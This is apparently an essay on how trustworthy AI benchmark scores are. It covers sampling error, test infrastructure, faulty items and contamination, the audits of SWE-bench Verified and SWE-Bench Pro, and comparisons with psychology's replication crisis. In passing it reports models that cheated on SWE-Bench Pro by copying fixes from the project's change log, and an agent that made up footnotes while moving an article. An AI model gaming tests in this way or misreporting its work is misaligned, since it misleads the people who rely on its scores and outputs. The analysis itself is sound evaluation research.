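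Miller also calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, a benchmark needs 969 independent items to detect a true 3-point difference four times out of five. With 198 items and one answer per item, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 13.2 points. Collecting ten answers per item lowers this to 7.5 points, but collecting even more answers wouldn't help much without adding items.

### A thousand questions about a hundred things

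The standard formula treats items as independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several questions. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between scores within a group. On results from Anthropic's models, this correction raised DROP's standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated ones. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, but grew by only 10% on a reading test with three or four questions per passage.

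Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much a score's error grows when a test includes many variants of the same problems. The study used GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K problems into templates so that a program can generate variants by changing the names and numbers. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer thousands of variants, then drew 1,000 different tests of 100 problems each. When every problem came from a different template, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When each test had ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary formula gave nearly the same margin of error in both cases, so with ten templates its 95% interval contained the right score only 51% of the time.

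The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are also grouped, since they come from just 12 software projects, but the grouping matters much less. Qiu found that for a typical system, only about 3% of the variation in results was between projects. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects, instead of from all 500 tasks at random, raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. The effect of grouping therefore depends on the test, and a team can estimate it beforehand from the published results of other systems, of which Qiu needed only ten.

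### The software around the model

People can run the same benchmark in different ways. Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter examines each stage of producing a score, starting with GPQA-Diamond because it is so simple. The four evaluation programs it compares word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different wordings and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open models, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. It could not tell whether the settings caused any of this variation, because with only 198 questions, scores varied about as much between runs with the same settings.

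The effects are much larger for agents. An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a command line. The software that supplies the tools and instructions is called a scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's, a Chinese open model, by up to 15, which is several times the margin from sampling. Testers can give every model the same simple scaffold, which makes the comparison fair but may limit some models' performance. Or they can use each company's own product, which shows what people can get from a model but makes it hard to tell whether the score is due to the model or the product.

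Outside testers often run open models through a hosting company, which can introduce more errors. Epoch AI ran the same models through many hosts and found answers cut off early, empty replies and requests rejected because of rate limits. In one case, the setting that controls how hard a model reasons never reached Amazon's service, so the low, medium and high versions all performed alike. In this comparison, Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. It does not do this for the scores it publishes, so the gaps it found between hosts are larger than a careful tester would get. These faults affected new models most, which are also the models people most want scores for.

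The computer that an agent works on also affects its score. Anthropic noticed that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory for each task. Anthropic's servers stopped a task as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's servers let it go over for a while. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares runs of the same Claude model under six limits, from strict enforcement to no limit.

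Raising the memory limit to three times the recommended amount cut the share of tasks that crashed from 5.8% to 2.1%, but scores hardly moved, because most of the crashed attempts were failing anyway. Beyond that point, scores rose faster than crashes fell because the extra memory made the test easier. With no limit, the total gain was 6 points. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of software packages, which works under a generous limit but runs out of memory under a strict one. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and finish under either limit. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on the memory limit, even when both run on identical servers.

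Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. It has rigorously tested only its own models. It advises doubting any lead of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. That allowance is in addition to the sampling error. If a company's server adds 2 points to its model's score on every run, averaging a hundred runs will make the score more precise but won't remove the extra points.

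### Finding the broken items

Some benchmark items have a wrong answer in the key or a question that can be read in two ways. Checking every item by hand takes a lot of work, since MMLU alone has about 14,000. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use the models' answers to decide which items a person should check first.

They start from the common practice of adding up the marks and treating the total as a full summary of a model's ability. If that practice is sound, it follows mathematically that the chance of a correct answer has this form:

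> chance of a correct answer = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Psychologists call this formula the Rasch model. It implies that a stronger AI model has a better chance on every item, so across many models the marks on any two items should tend to rise and fall together. An item that weak models get right and strong models get wrong breaks this pattern and may be faulty. One such item, from a safety benchmark called AIR-Bench, asks in mock-Australian slang for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, who runs a technology company. It tests whether the model will write a demeaning stereotype. Models that didn't know the slang wrote about actual birds and got better marks.

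Truong and colleagues at Stanford ranked the items of nine benchmarks in this way and had experts review the 50 most suspicious from each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the experts confirmed serious faults in 42 of the 50 (84%). In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had misread a seven as a three, which left a grammar question with no correct option.

They put the share of invalid items in GSM8K at about 5%, citing another team's corrected version of the test. (The labels they took from that version for their own experiment mark 88 of 997 items as invalid, which is nearly 9%.) Models now score so close to the maximum on GSM8K that even 5% is enough to change their order. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom on the original test and second from the top on the corrected one.

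Automatic marking causes far more errors than the questions do, at least on GSM8K. In one problem about the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the answer is 7 dollars, but the marking program rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues used a language model to help check the first 100 items in results from HELM, Stanford's public leaderboard, and found faults in about 30. The marking was wrong in 28 of those, one question was ambiguous, and another had a wrong answer key. A better marking program would avoid most of these faults.

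The method needs results from many models, preferably 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. It can't detect an item that every model gets wrong, because such an item doesn't correlate with anything. It also assumes that a single ability underlies the total score, which Kearns's three factors call into question. A perfectly good item on a skill that strong models happen to lack would look faulty too, so a person has to make the final decision.

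### Detecting answers that a model has seen

Unlike faulty items, which mostly lower scores unfairly, contamination gives models marks they don't deserve. It can happen without bad faith, as with the baker problem that a teacher posted online. In a test built from real software projects, the correct repair is part of the project's current code, so a company that trains on that code has trained on the answer even if it never downloaded the benchmark.

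The most direct check is a parallel test, a set of new items that match the old ones in subject, style and difficulty. Suppose model A scores 92% on an old 1,000-item arithmetic test and 83% on a new one, while model B goes from 90% to 88%. The new items may be slightly harder than their writers intended, which would explain B's loss of 2 points. A's loss of 9 points is too large for that, so A was probably trained on some of the old items. Comparing the drops of several models is safer than judging one alone, because any difference in difficulty affects them all.

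Sampling error limits this check as well. The two tests have different items, so they can't be compared item by item, which would be more precise. Each drop in the example has a margin of error of about 3 points, so contamination that raised a score by a point or two would go unnoticed. The check also can't detect training on huge numbers of similar problems, the practice Karpathy described, because that raises scores on both tests. Once the new items are public, they can end up in training data too.

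### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

SWE-bench, the best-known test of AI programming, had all of these errors. Published in 2023, it uses bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write the fix itself. A program then runs tests the model has not seen. Some check that the reported problem is gone, and others check that everything else still works.

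SWE-bench's hidden tests often rejected good repairs, so OpenAI paid software engineers to examine 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three engineers on each. They kept 500, which OpenAI released in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the new set as a more reliable, human-validated measure. OpenAI wanted it partly to judge whether its own models were becoming dangerously autonomous. Other companies soon reported their scores on it whenever they launched a model.

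By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a good repair did not need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the task description, so a repair that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the task description did not include. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed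 three.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a good model kept failing them. The 82 flawed tasks it found are 16.4% of the full 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, which may also have flaws. Even so, if all 82 were impossible, an otherwise perfect programmer would score 83.6%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%.

The audit also made some successes look suspicious, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One requires a setting named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the project, Django, had introduced a setting of that name in about version 4.1. A model that hadn't memorized this would have had to guess the name. The two kinds of fault had combined, so that broken tests rewarded models that had memorized the answers.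 Some of the 31 solutions may have been good guesses, but together they are worth 6.2 points, as much as the whole field had gained in six months.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three had memorised at least some of the material. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from code that a repair had removed. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and the exact repair from the task's identification number alone. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for leaks. These examples are convincing evidence that the models had been trained on some of the tasks, but they do not show how many points this added to each model's score, and OpenAI gave no estimate.

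On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other companies to do the same. Its interests were mixed, because it had helped to make the test and its rivals did well on it, but it had also published evidence against its own model. OpenAI recommended using SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test, until a better one was available.

### What happened to the replacement

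Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, released SWE-Bench Pro with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The accompanying paper, *SWE-Bench Pro*, describes the benchmark as contamination-resistant and reports a best score of 23.3%, for GPT-5. The best models were then solving about three-quarters of SWE-bench Verified, but Pro's tasks are longer and harder, so nobody could tell how much of the gap came from memorised solutions to the older benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, adopted Pro for its public dashboard, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes running every model with the same scaffold for fairness.

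The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, then drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had a language model judge whether the agents' repairs worked. According to VentureBeat, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct repairs 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. Datacurve had an interest in that result, and 30 tasks per benchmark is a small sample.

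OpenAI had no such interest when it reached much the same conclusion in the summer of 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of those as broken, while human engineers, working five to a task, counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task in which the description specified one space but the hidden test required two.

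If 200 tasks were impossible, no model could have scored above 72.6%, but the best had scored 80.3%, so some of the broken tasks must have been passable. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, also found that some models had cheated by copying the correct repair from the project's log of past changes. Some errors therefore lowered Pro scores while others raised them, and there is no reason to think that they cancelled out.

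Artificial Analysis had already replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its ranking of coding agents in June. OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 went from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Changing one of the ranking's three tests raised Codex's score by 11 points, far more than most of the leads that companies advertise.

OpenAI did not recommend another replacement. SWE-bench Verified is still used in places, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now has the label "Flawed" above results for the 484 tasks that run properly on its machines. DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never submitted to the projects, which limits contamination, as Epoch AI notes. DeepSWE stayed in the ranking for four months, until FrontierCode replaced it in October 2026, according to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index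 Methodology*. FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. A new version followed in November, with 132 tasks that its makers keep private.

Careful tasks like these take experienced programmers a long time to write, so the cleaner tests are much smaller. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, while SWE-bench Verified has 500. For an agent that solves 70% of the tasks in a single run, the sampling margin is about 8 points on DeepSWE and about 4 on SWE-bench Verified.

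## Do AI results replicate, and how does the record compare with psychology's?

Most AI papers use scores to argue that one method beats another. Testing such a conclusion means repeating the comparison with new data. Psychologists have done this for many of their published findings, and the results were poor enough that researchers in other fields, including AI, began to worry about their own findings.

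### When psychologists repeated their experiments

In November 2011 a group of psychologists started repeating studies from the 2008 issues of three important journals. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, published by the Open Science Collaboration in 2015 with 270 authors, reported on 100 of these replications. By default each team repeated the last experiment in an article, and it had to name one key result before collecting data. The teams used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original researchers to review their plans, and registered the plans publicly so that nobody could quietly change the analysis later.

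Of the 100 original studies, 97 reported a positive result. The replications were large enough that about 89 of these should have shown up again if the original estimates were right, but only 35 (36%) did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 in the original studies to 0.20 in the replications.

The 36% figure includes only replications that found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The replication teams judged that 39% of the studies had replicated. When the project pooled the original and new data for each study, 68% of the effects were still significant, but that assumes the original results were unbiased. Effects in social psychology replicated half as often as those in cognitive psychology (25% against 50%). The teams' expertise made little difference, while the strength of the original evidence mattered much more. Of 32 findings with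 a p-value below 0.001, 20 replicated, compared with only two of the 11 with a p-value above 0.04.

That pattern fits the usual explanation, which starts with small samples. Suppose many teams each compare two groups of 20 people, and the true difference between the groups is 0.2 standard deviations. A measured difference has to reach about 0.62 to count as statistically significant. Roughly one team in ten reaches that threshold by luck, and it then reports an effect at least three times too large. If journals publish that study and the other nine go unpublished, the literature contains only the exaggerated result. A careful replication will find a much smaller effect or none, even though nobody made a mistake.

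Flexible analysis makes this worse. A researcher who measures five unrelated outcomes, with no real effect on any of them, has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant result, and can then write the paper about that one. The Open Science Collaboration considered such selection a plausible cause of its results but did not claim to have proved it. A replication can also fail by chance or because the setting changed. The Collaboration said it had not established any of the 100 effects as either true or false.

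### The larger replication of 2026

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, April 2026) was a broader test, covering 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. About half the papers replicated (49.3%), and the rate for psychology was almost the same (49.0%). The rate was slightly lower for economics and business. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. These papers appeared between 2009 and 2018 in a different set of journals, so the rise from 36% to 49% does not show that psychology had improved. The rate also depends heavily on the definition of success, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions.

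The work was part of a programme called SCORE, which also looked at what happens when researchers reanalyse the original data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers assessed. Researchers tried to reproduce 143 papers and got exactly the published result for 54%. Where the original team had shared both data and code, the figure was 77%. In another part of the programme, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, using any reasonable method they chose. They agreed with the original conclusion 74% of the time, but came very close to the original effect size only 34% of the time. Benchmark scores similarly vary when testers choose different prompts or scaffolds.

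Tyner and colleagues add that a successful replication can mislead too, if it shares the original study's faulty measure.

### Re-tests in machine learning

Machine-learning experiments ought to be easier to repeat than psychology experiments, since they test programs rather than people, who can get bored or guess the hypothesis. But in 2018 and 2019, researchers re-tested work in two active areas and found the results surprisingly fragile. One was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Training depends partly on random numbers, and changing only those numbers could make the same algorithm look like two different ones. Many papers had reported only a few training runs, so an algorithm could have come out ahead by chance.

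The other area was recommender systems, which suggest films or products. The re-testers had trouble getting many recent neural-network methods to run as described. Older and much simpler methods, when properly tuned, often beat the ones that did run. The new methods had looked good because their inventors compared them with weak baselines.

A review by Liao, Taori and colleagues covers both areas. They examined 107 surveys from across machine learning and found surprisingly consistent complaints. They write that advances "often evaporate under closer scrutiny" or apply less widely than hoped. They separate failures of internal validity, such as comparison with a badly tuned rival, from failures of external validity, where a fair result on one dataset doesn't carry over to others. Because the review draws on surveys of known problems, it shows what tends to go wrong but not how often.

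### Leakage

Machine-learning researchers normally train a model on one part of their data and test it on the rest. The test is fair only if the model has learned nothing from the test data and does not rely on information it would lack in real use. Violating either condition is called leakage, and benchmark contamination is one form of it.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews from fields that had adopted machine learning and found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. For example, one model predicted which patients had high blood pressure from inputs that included whether they took drugs for it. A study of tissue samples put images from the same patients in both the training and test data, although its claim was about new patients. A study of autism left out the borderline cases, which are the hardest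 to diagnose.

Other mistakes occur when researchers prepare the data. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a researcher copies those 50 records several times to give the model more examples of it. If the researcher splits the data into training and test sets after copying, some patients end up in both. The model can then appear to diagnose those patients when it is only recognising their records.

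Kapoor and Narayanan examined one field in detail, the prediction of civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one paper, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together, so the filled-in values carried information about the test cases. Two more incorrectly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth used proxies for the outcome as model inputs. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression. They could not have found the errors by reading the papers, because the errors were in the code and data.

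The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers with errors, across 30 fields, by May 2024. One review on the list found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers that used machine learning to predict court decisions and similar outcomes. The total of 648 is a lower bound because most reviewers read the papers but not the code. It also can't be used as a failure rate, because the list includes only reviews that found errors.

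Kapoor and Narayanan also limit their claim to science that uses machine learning to study something else, such as war or disease. They exclude contests in which an independent organiser holds the test data, and research on machine-learning methods themselves. They define "reproducibility" unusually broadly, requiring the analysis to be correct. Rerunning a leaky study's code on its own data gives the same inflated score, so the study would count as reproducible by the ordinary definition.

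### An audit of bug prediction

More recent evidence comes from software defect prediction, where researchers train models to guess which parts of a program contain bugs. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 1,585 studies in this field appeared between 2019 and 2023, and drew a random sample of 101. Two reviewers read each paper and checked it for nine kinds of problem.

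The reviewers found 427 problems, with a median of four per paper, and only one paper had none. These figures slightly overstate the trouble, because the audit counts a paywall as a problem and about half the papers were behind one. Other problems were more serious. In 24 papers the researchers had not tested their models on data kept out of training, and in seven more the reviewers couldn't tell. About 40% of the papers whose models sorted code into buggy and clean gave no measure that would let a reader compare the model with guessing.

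Statistical testing was a weakness even where researchers used it. Of the 46 papers with significance tests, 18 made no allowance for running many of them. The median number of tests was 24. With 24 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive is

> 1 − 0.95²⁴ = 71%

Two papers in the sample, both cited by other researchers, contained phrases such as "novel insects" where the writers meant "new bugs", a sign that someone had run copied text through translation software to get past plagiarism checkers.

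Destefanis and colleagues did not rerun any experiments, so their audit shows how many results would be hard to check, not how many are wrong. Most of the studies they audited used small, conventional models, and the field's standards may be lower than those of the leading AI conferences.

### The case for rankings

Moritz Hardt accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he works, he lists gaming, bias, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world, and writes, "All of this is true." He develops his reply to the critics in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). He is puzzled that benchmarks drove progress anyway, although researchers broke the main rule for using them.

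The rule is to keep the test data locked away. Its purpose becomes clear from a little statistics. Suppose a test has n items and researchers choose k models before seeing any scores. With 95% confidence, the score of every one of those models is within

> √( ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n )

of its true accuracy. For 10,000 items and one model, that is 1.4 percentage points. For a million models it is only 3.0 points, so the sheer number of models does little harm.

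The guarantee fails when researchers use the scores to design the next model. In the worst case, the error grows roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of attempts and n is the number of test items, so after 10,000 attempts on 10,000 items the guarantee no longer usefully limits the error. For example, a cheat could submit thousands of sets of random guesses, keep those that scored above average, and combine them by majority vote. The score would climb steadily, even though the resulting model would do no better than chance on new items.

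Image researchers could have done this kind of damage by accident, since anyone could download the datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, appears in more than 15,000 papers, and each paper may involve many evaluations. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was the centre of competition in computer vision for nearly a decade.

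### A new test set for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to check for the damage. They chose photographs from the original sources and a similar period, and followed the original labelling instructions. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the labelling that students had done for the original. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and the researchers ran a decade's worth of models on them.

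Every model did worse, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, a drop equal to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking barely changed. The table shows some of the ImageNet results.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
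| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into parts:

> drop in score = overfitting to the old items + difference in difficulty + luck of the draw

With 10,000 images, luck could explain at most about one point of the drop. If overfitting explained the rest, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. Instead, each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10, so the newer models' lead over older ones was larger on images that nobody had tuned for.

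The remaining explanation is that the new images were harder. Recht and colleagues could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. They had tried hard to copy the original procedure, but a small difference in how people filtered the photographs still moved scores by more than ten points. An ImageNet accuracy of 83% therefore means little by itself, and claims that models had passed human accuracy look doubtful.

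The reason reuse did so little harm is less certain. Probably it is that researchers, unlike the cheat with the random guesses, try changes they have some reason to expect will help with photographs in general, and copy the ones that work. Hardt, however, writes that the field never worked out why its method should be sound and "got away with it mostly by sheer luck".

### ImageNot, and where rankings stop holding

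The new ImageNet test used the same kind of photographs as the old one. For a much harsher test, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but as different from it as they could make it, using noisy material from the web. They then trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on the new data. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

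Hardt concludes that the lasting scientific product of a benchmark is its ranking, and that scores don't carry over even to a similar dataset. The evidence for this is good, but it mostly concerns models that were far apart to begin with. AlexNet was 26 points behind the leader on the old ImageNet test, so nobody would expect it to catch up on a new one. The designs tested on ImageNot also came from different years, with real advances in between. At the top of the table, PNASNet led NASNet by 0.4 points on the old test, the size of lead companies usually argue about, and the two tied on the new one.

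Rankings also become less informative as models improve on a benchmark. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' scores under the original labels with their scores under a more careful set. The two were closely correlated for the weaker half of the models, but less so for the stronger ones, several of which matched the careful labels better than the original labels did. At that level, a higher ImageNet score could partly mean that a model had learned the original labellers' habits, including their mistakes.

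### Why language models are different

Hardt thinks the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to large language models, for reasons unrelated to honesty. Researchers then trained every model on the same training set, so a difference in scores came from a difference in design. For language models, each company gathers its own training text, and outsiders don't know what is in it. One model may have seen thousands of problems like those on the test, and another very few. Hardt compares them to a weaker student who crammed for the exam and a better one who didn't, where the weaker student may score higher.

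The other change is that a language model can attempt almost any task, so benchmark makers combine many tests into one ranking. Such rankings have an old problem from voting theory. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tests and loses on the other two. A's average place is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Now add a weak model, C, which comes last on the first three tests but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average place is now 1.8 and B's is still 1.6, so B leads even though A's and B's answers haven't changed.

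Ranking by average score avoids that particular reversal but gives more weight to the tests with the widest spread of scores. Hardt argues more generally that no perfect way of combining rankings exists, and that including more diverse tasks makes the result more sensitive to irrelevant changes. Later sections cover people who exploit this sensitivity on purpose, but the ranking can be unstable even if nobody does.

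He also points to a problem that gets worse as models improve. When a model can do things that its human examiners can't, its work is hard to mark, so testers use other models as judges. Those judges tend to favour their own output. Statistical methods can correct this bias using a small number of human marks, but when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would.

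### Training every model before the test

Because models' training data is unknown, Hardt proposes training each model a little further on the same set of practice problems for the task before testing it. This takes much less compute than training from scratch. Models already trained on similar problems gain little from the practice, while those new to the format catch up, so the remaining difference should better reflect the models themselves.

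Earlier studies found that models often rank quite differently on closely related tests, and that training them before testing brings the rankings closer together. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tests a version of this method for benchmarks that have no practice set. Each model trains on one example from the benchmark, then practises on the remaining questions by reinforcement learning before being scored on them. Without this preparation, models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two collections of mathematical word problems. With it, the two rankings agreed much more closely.

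Agreement between rankings is evidence of what psychologists call convergent validity, but it doesn't prove that the new ranking is right, because the preparation might reward models that pick up a format quickly. The ranking is useful to a researcher who wants to know which model has the most potential. It may be less useful to a hospital that will use a chatbot as it comes, and that may be well served by a model already trained heavily for medicine. The method also requires training each model further, which testers can do only if they have its weights or the company sells that service. This rules out some of the models people most want to compare.

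### The two fields compared

A psychology paper typically claims that something is true of people in general, whereas a machine-learning paper claims that a new method does better than the old ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that beating the best score on a benchmark is the main way to justify a new algorithm. A claim about a higher score is narrower than a claim about people in general, and so easier to replicate. The broader claim that the winning model reasons better or understands more depends on the validity of the benchmark.

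Repeating a study can also take far less work in machine learning. The psychologists needed 270 authors and about three years to repeat 100 studies. Recht and his three co-authors re-tested dozens of image models, with some help from paid labellers, because the models and code were already online. But only a few companies can afford to repeat the training of a leading language model, so re-testing one usually means asking the finished model more questions.

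Machine-learning researchers share data more readily, partly because many use the same public datasets. In the defect-prediction audit, 66% of papers linked to their data or identified it precisely, while SCORE could obtain data for 24% of social science papers. But only 19% of the papers in the audit linked to their code, and more than a third of those with links had at least one broken link. Code matters more in machine learning than in psychology, because finding leakage usually requires checking the code.

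A company that sells access to a closed language model can change or withdraw it, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the original test. Psychologists don't have this problem, because any university can recruit new volunteers. While the model is still available, outsiders can check its score. To test a company's claim that a new training method produced that score, they would also need the training data and a great deal of computing power.

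None of these studies gives a replication rate for AI that can be compared with psychology's 36% or 49%. Kapoor and Narayanan counted errors that reviewers had already found, and Destefanis and colleagues checked how researchers reported their experiments. Even a high rate would be only partly reassuring, because the two fields tend to fail in different ways. In psychology, the main suspected cause is chance. Small samples produce many fluke results, and journals select them for publication, but they usually disappear when someone repeats the study with new data. Machine learning has that problem too, as the reinforcement-learning re-tests showed, but many of its worst errors are systematic. A data leak, a weak baseline or a wrong answer key favours the same method every time. Repeating the civil-war studies with the original code would probably have confirmed their results, even on new data.

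## Do higher scores mean better work outside the test?

Finding the systematic faults that repetition misses requires comparing scores with results from outside the test, such as a proof that mathematicians accept, a repair that a software project adopts, or a report that an employer is willing to publish. This comparison tests predictive validity, which is whether scores forecast a separate result. The evidence from 2026 shows that the top-scoring models do better at such work than the bottom ones, but models with the same score don't always do equally good work, so scores measure usefulness only in part.

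### Scores that rise together

Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks rank 53 models in much the same order, whatever the benchmarks are labelled as measuring. This is evidence against the labels, but it also suggests that the tests measure something, because pure noise would not produce such similar rankings across that many models.

Epoch AI depends on this agreement for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. In October 2026 the leading models were within three points of each other. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 169, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A few weeks later Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) describe as higher than the trend before Astra would have predicted.

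Models can rank differently when the index covers only one subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Astra also set a record of 170 on mathematics.

Scores on different tests can also agree because the tests share a format, and an index built from similar tests will reflect that shared format. Evidence from outside the benchmarks is therefore more useful than another benchmark that agrees with the rest.

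### Problems with no answer key

The clearest evidence of this kind comes from mathematics. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page, OpenAI reports that it scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, and has already helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics. An open problem has no published answer for a model to have memorised, and other people can check the proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, credits Fable 5.2, the record-holder on Epoch AI's index, with solving two open problems in theoretical physics.

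These results are very hard to explain if high scores reflect only memorisation and tuning. The results are less useful for judging how well scores predict work in general. Nobody stated in advance what FrontierMath score a model would need before it could solve an open problem, and companies have more reason to announce the problems their models solved than the ones they didn't. Mathematics is also the profession whose work is most like a benchmark, because problems are stated exactly and a proof is either right or wrong. It is therefore where skill is most likely to carry over from tests to work.

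Epoch AI also tested whether skill carries over from one video game to its sequel. Slay the Spire, a strategy game, is nearly a decade old, so models have been trained on a great deal of writing about it. Its sequel came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The higher figure doesn't mean that Astra plays the sequel better, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Top human players win about 95% of the time there, against 85% in the original. But a model that had only memorised advice about the old game should have done much worse at the new one.

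### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Office work is less like a benchmark. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) starts from GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark of tasks from many occupations. GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on it, but the economic effects of AI remained modest, so the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three pieces of real work.

The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for one of Epoch AI's economic models. The agent's site ran, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. The second was to write an article about a forecasting survey. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in all, Ho would still rather have rewritten it from scratch. The third was the dull job of moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. One agent copied the main text to the first site but made up the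 footnotes.

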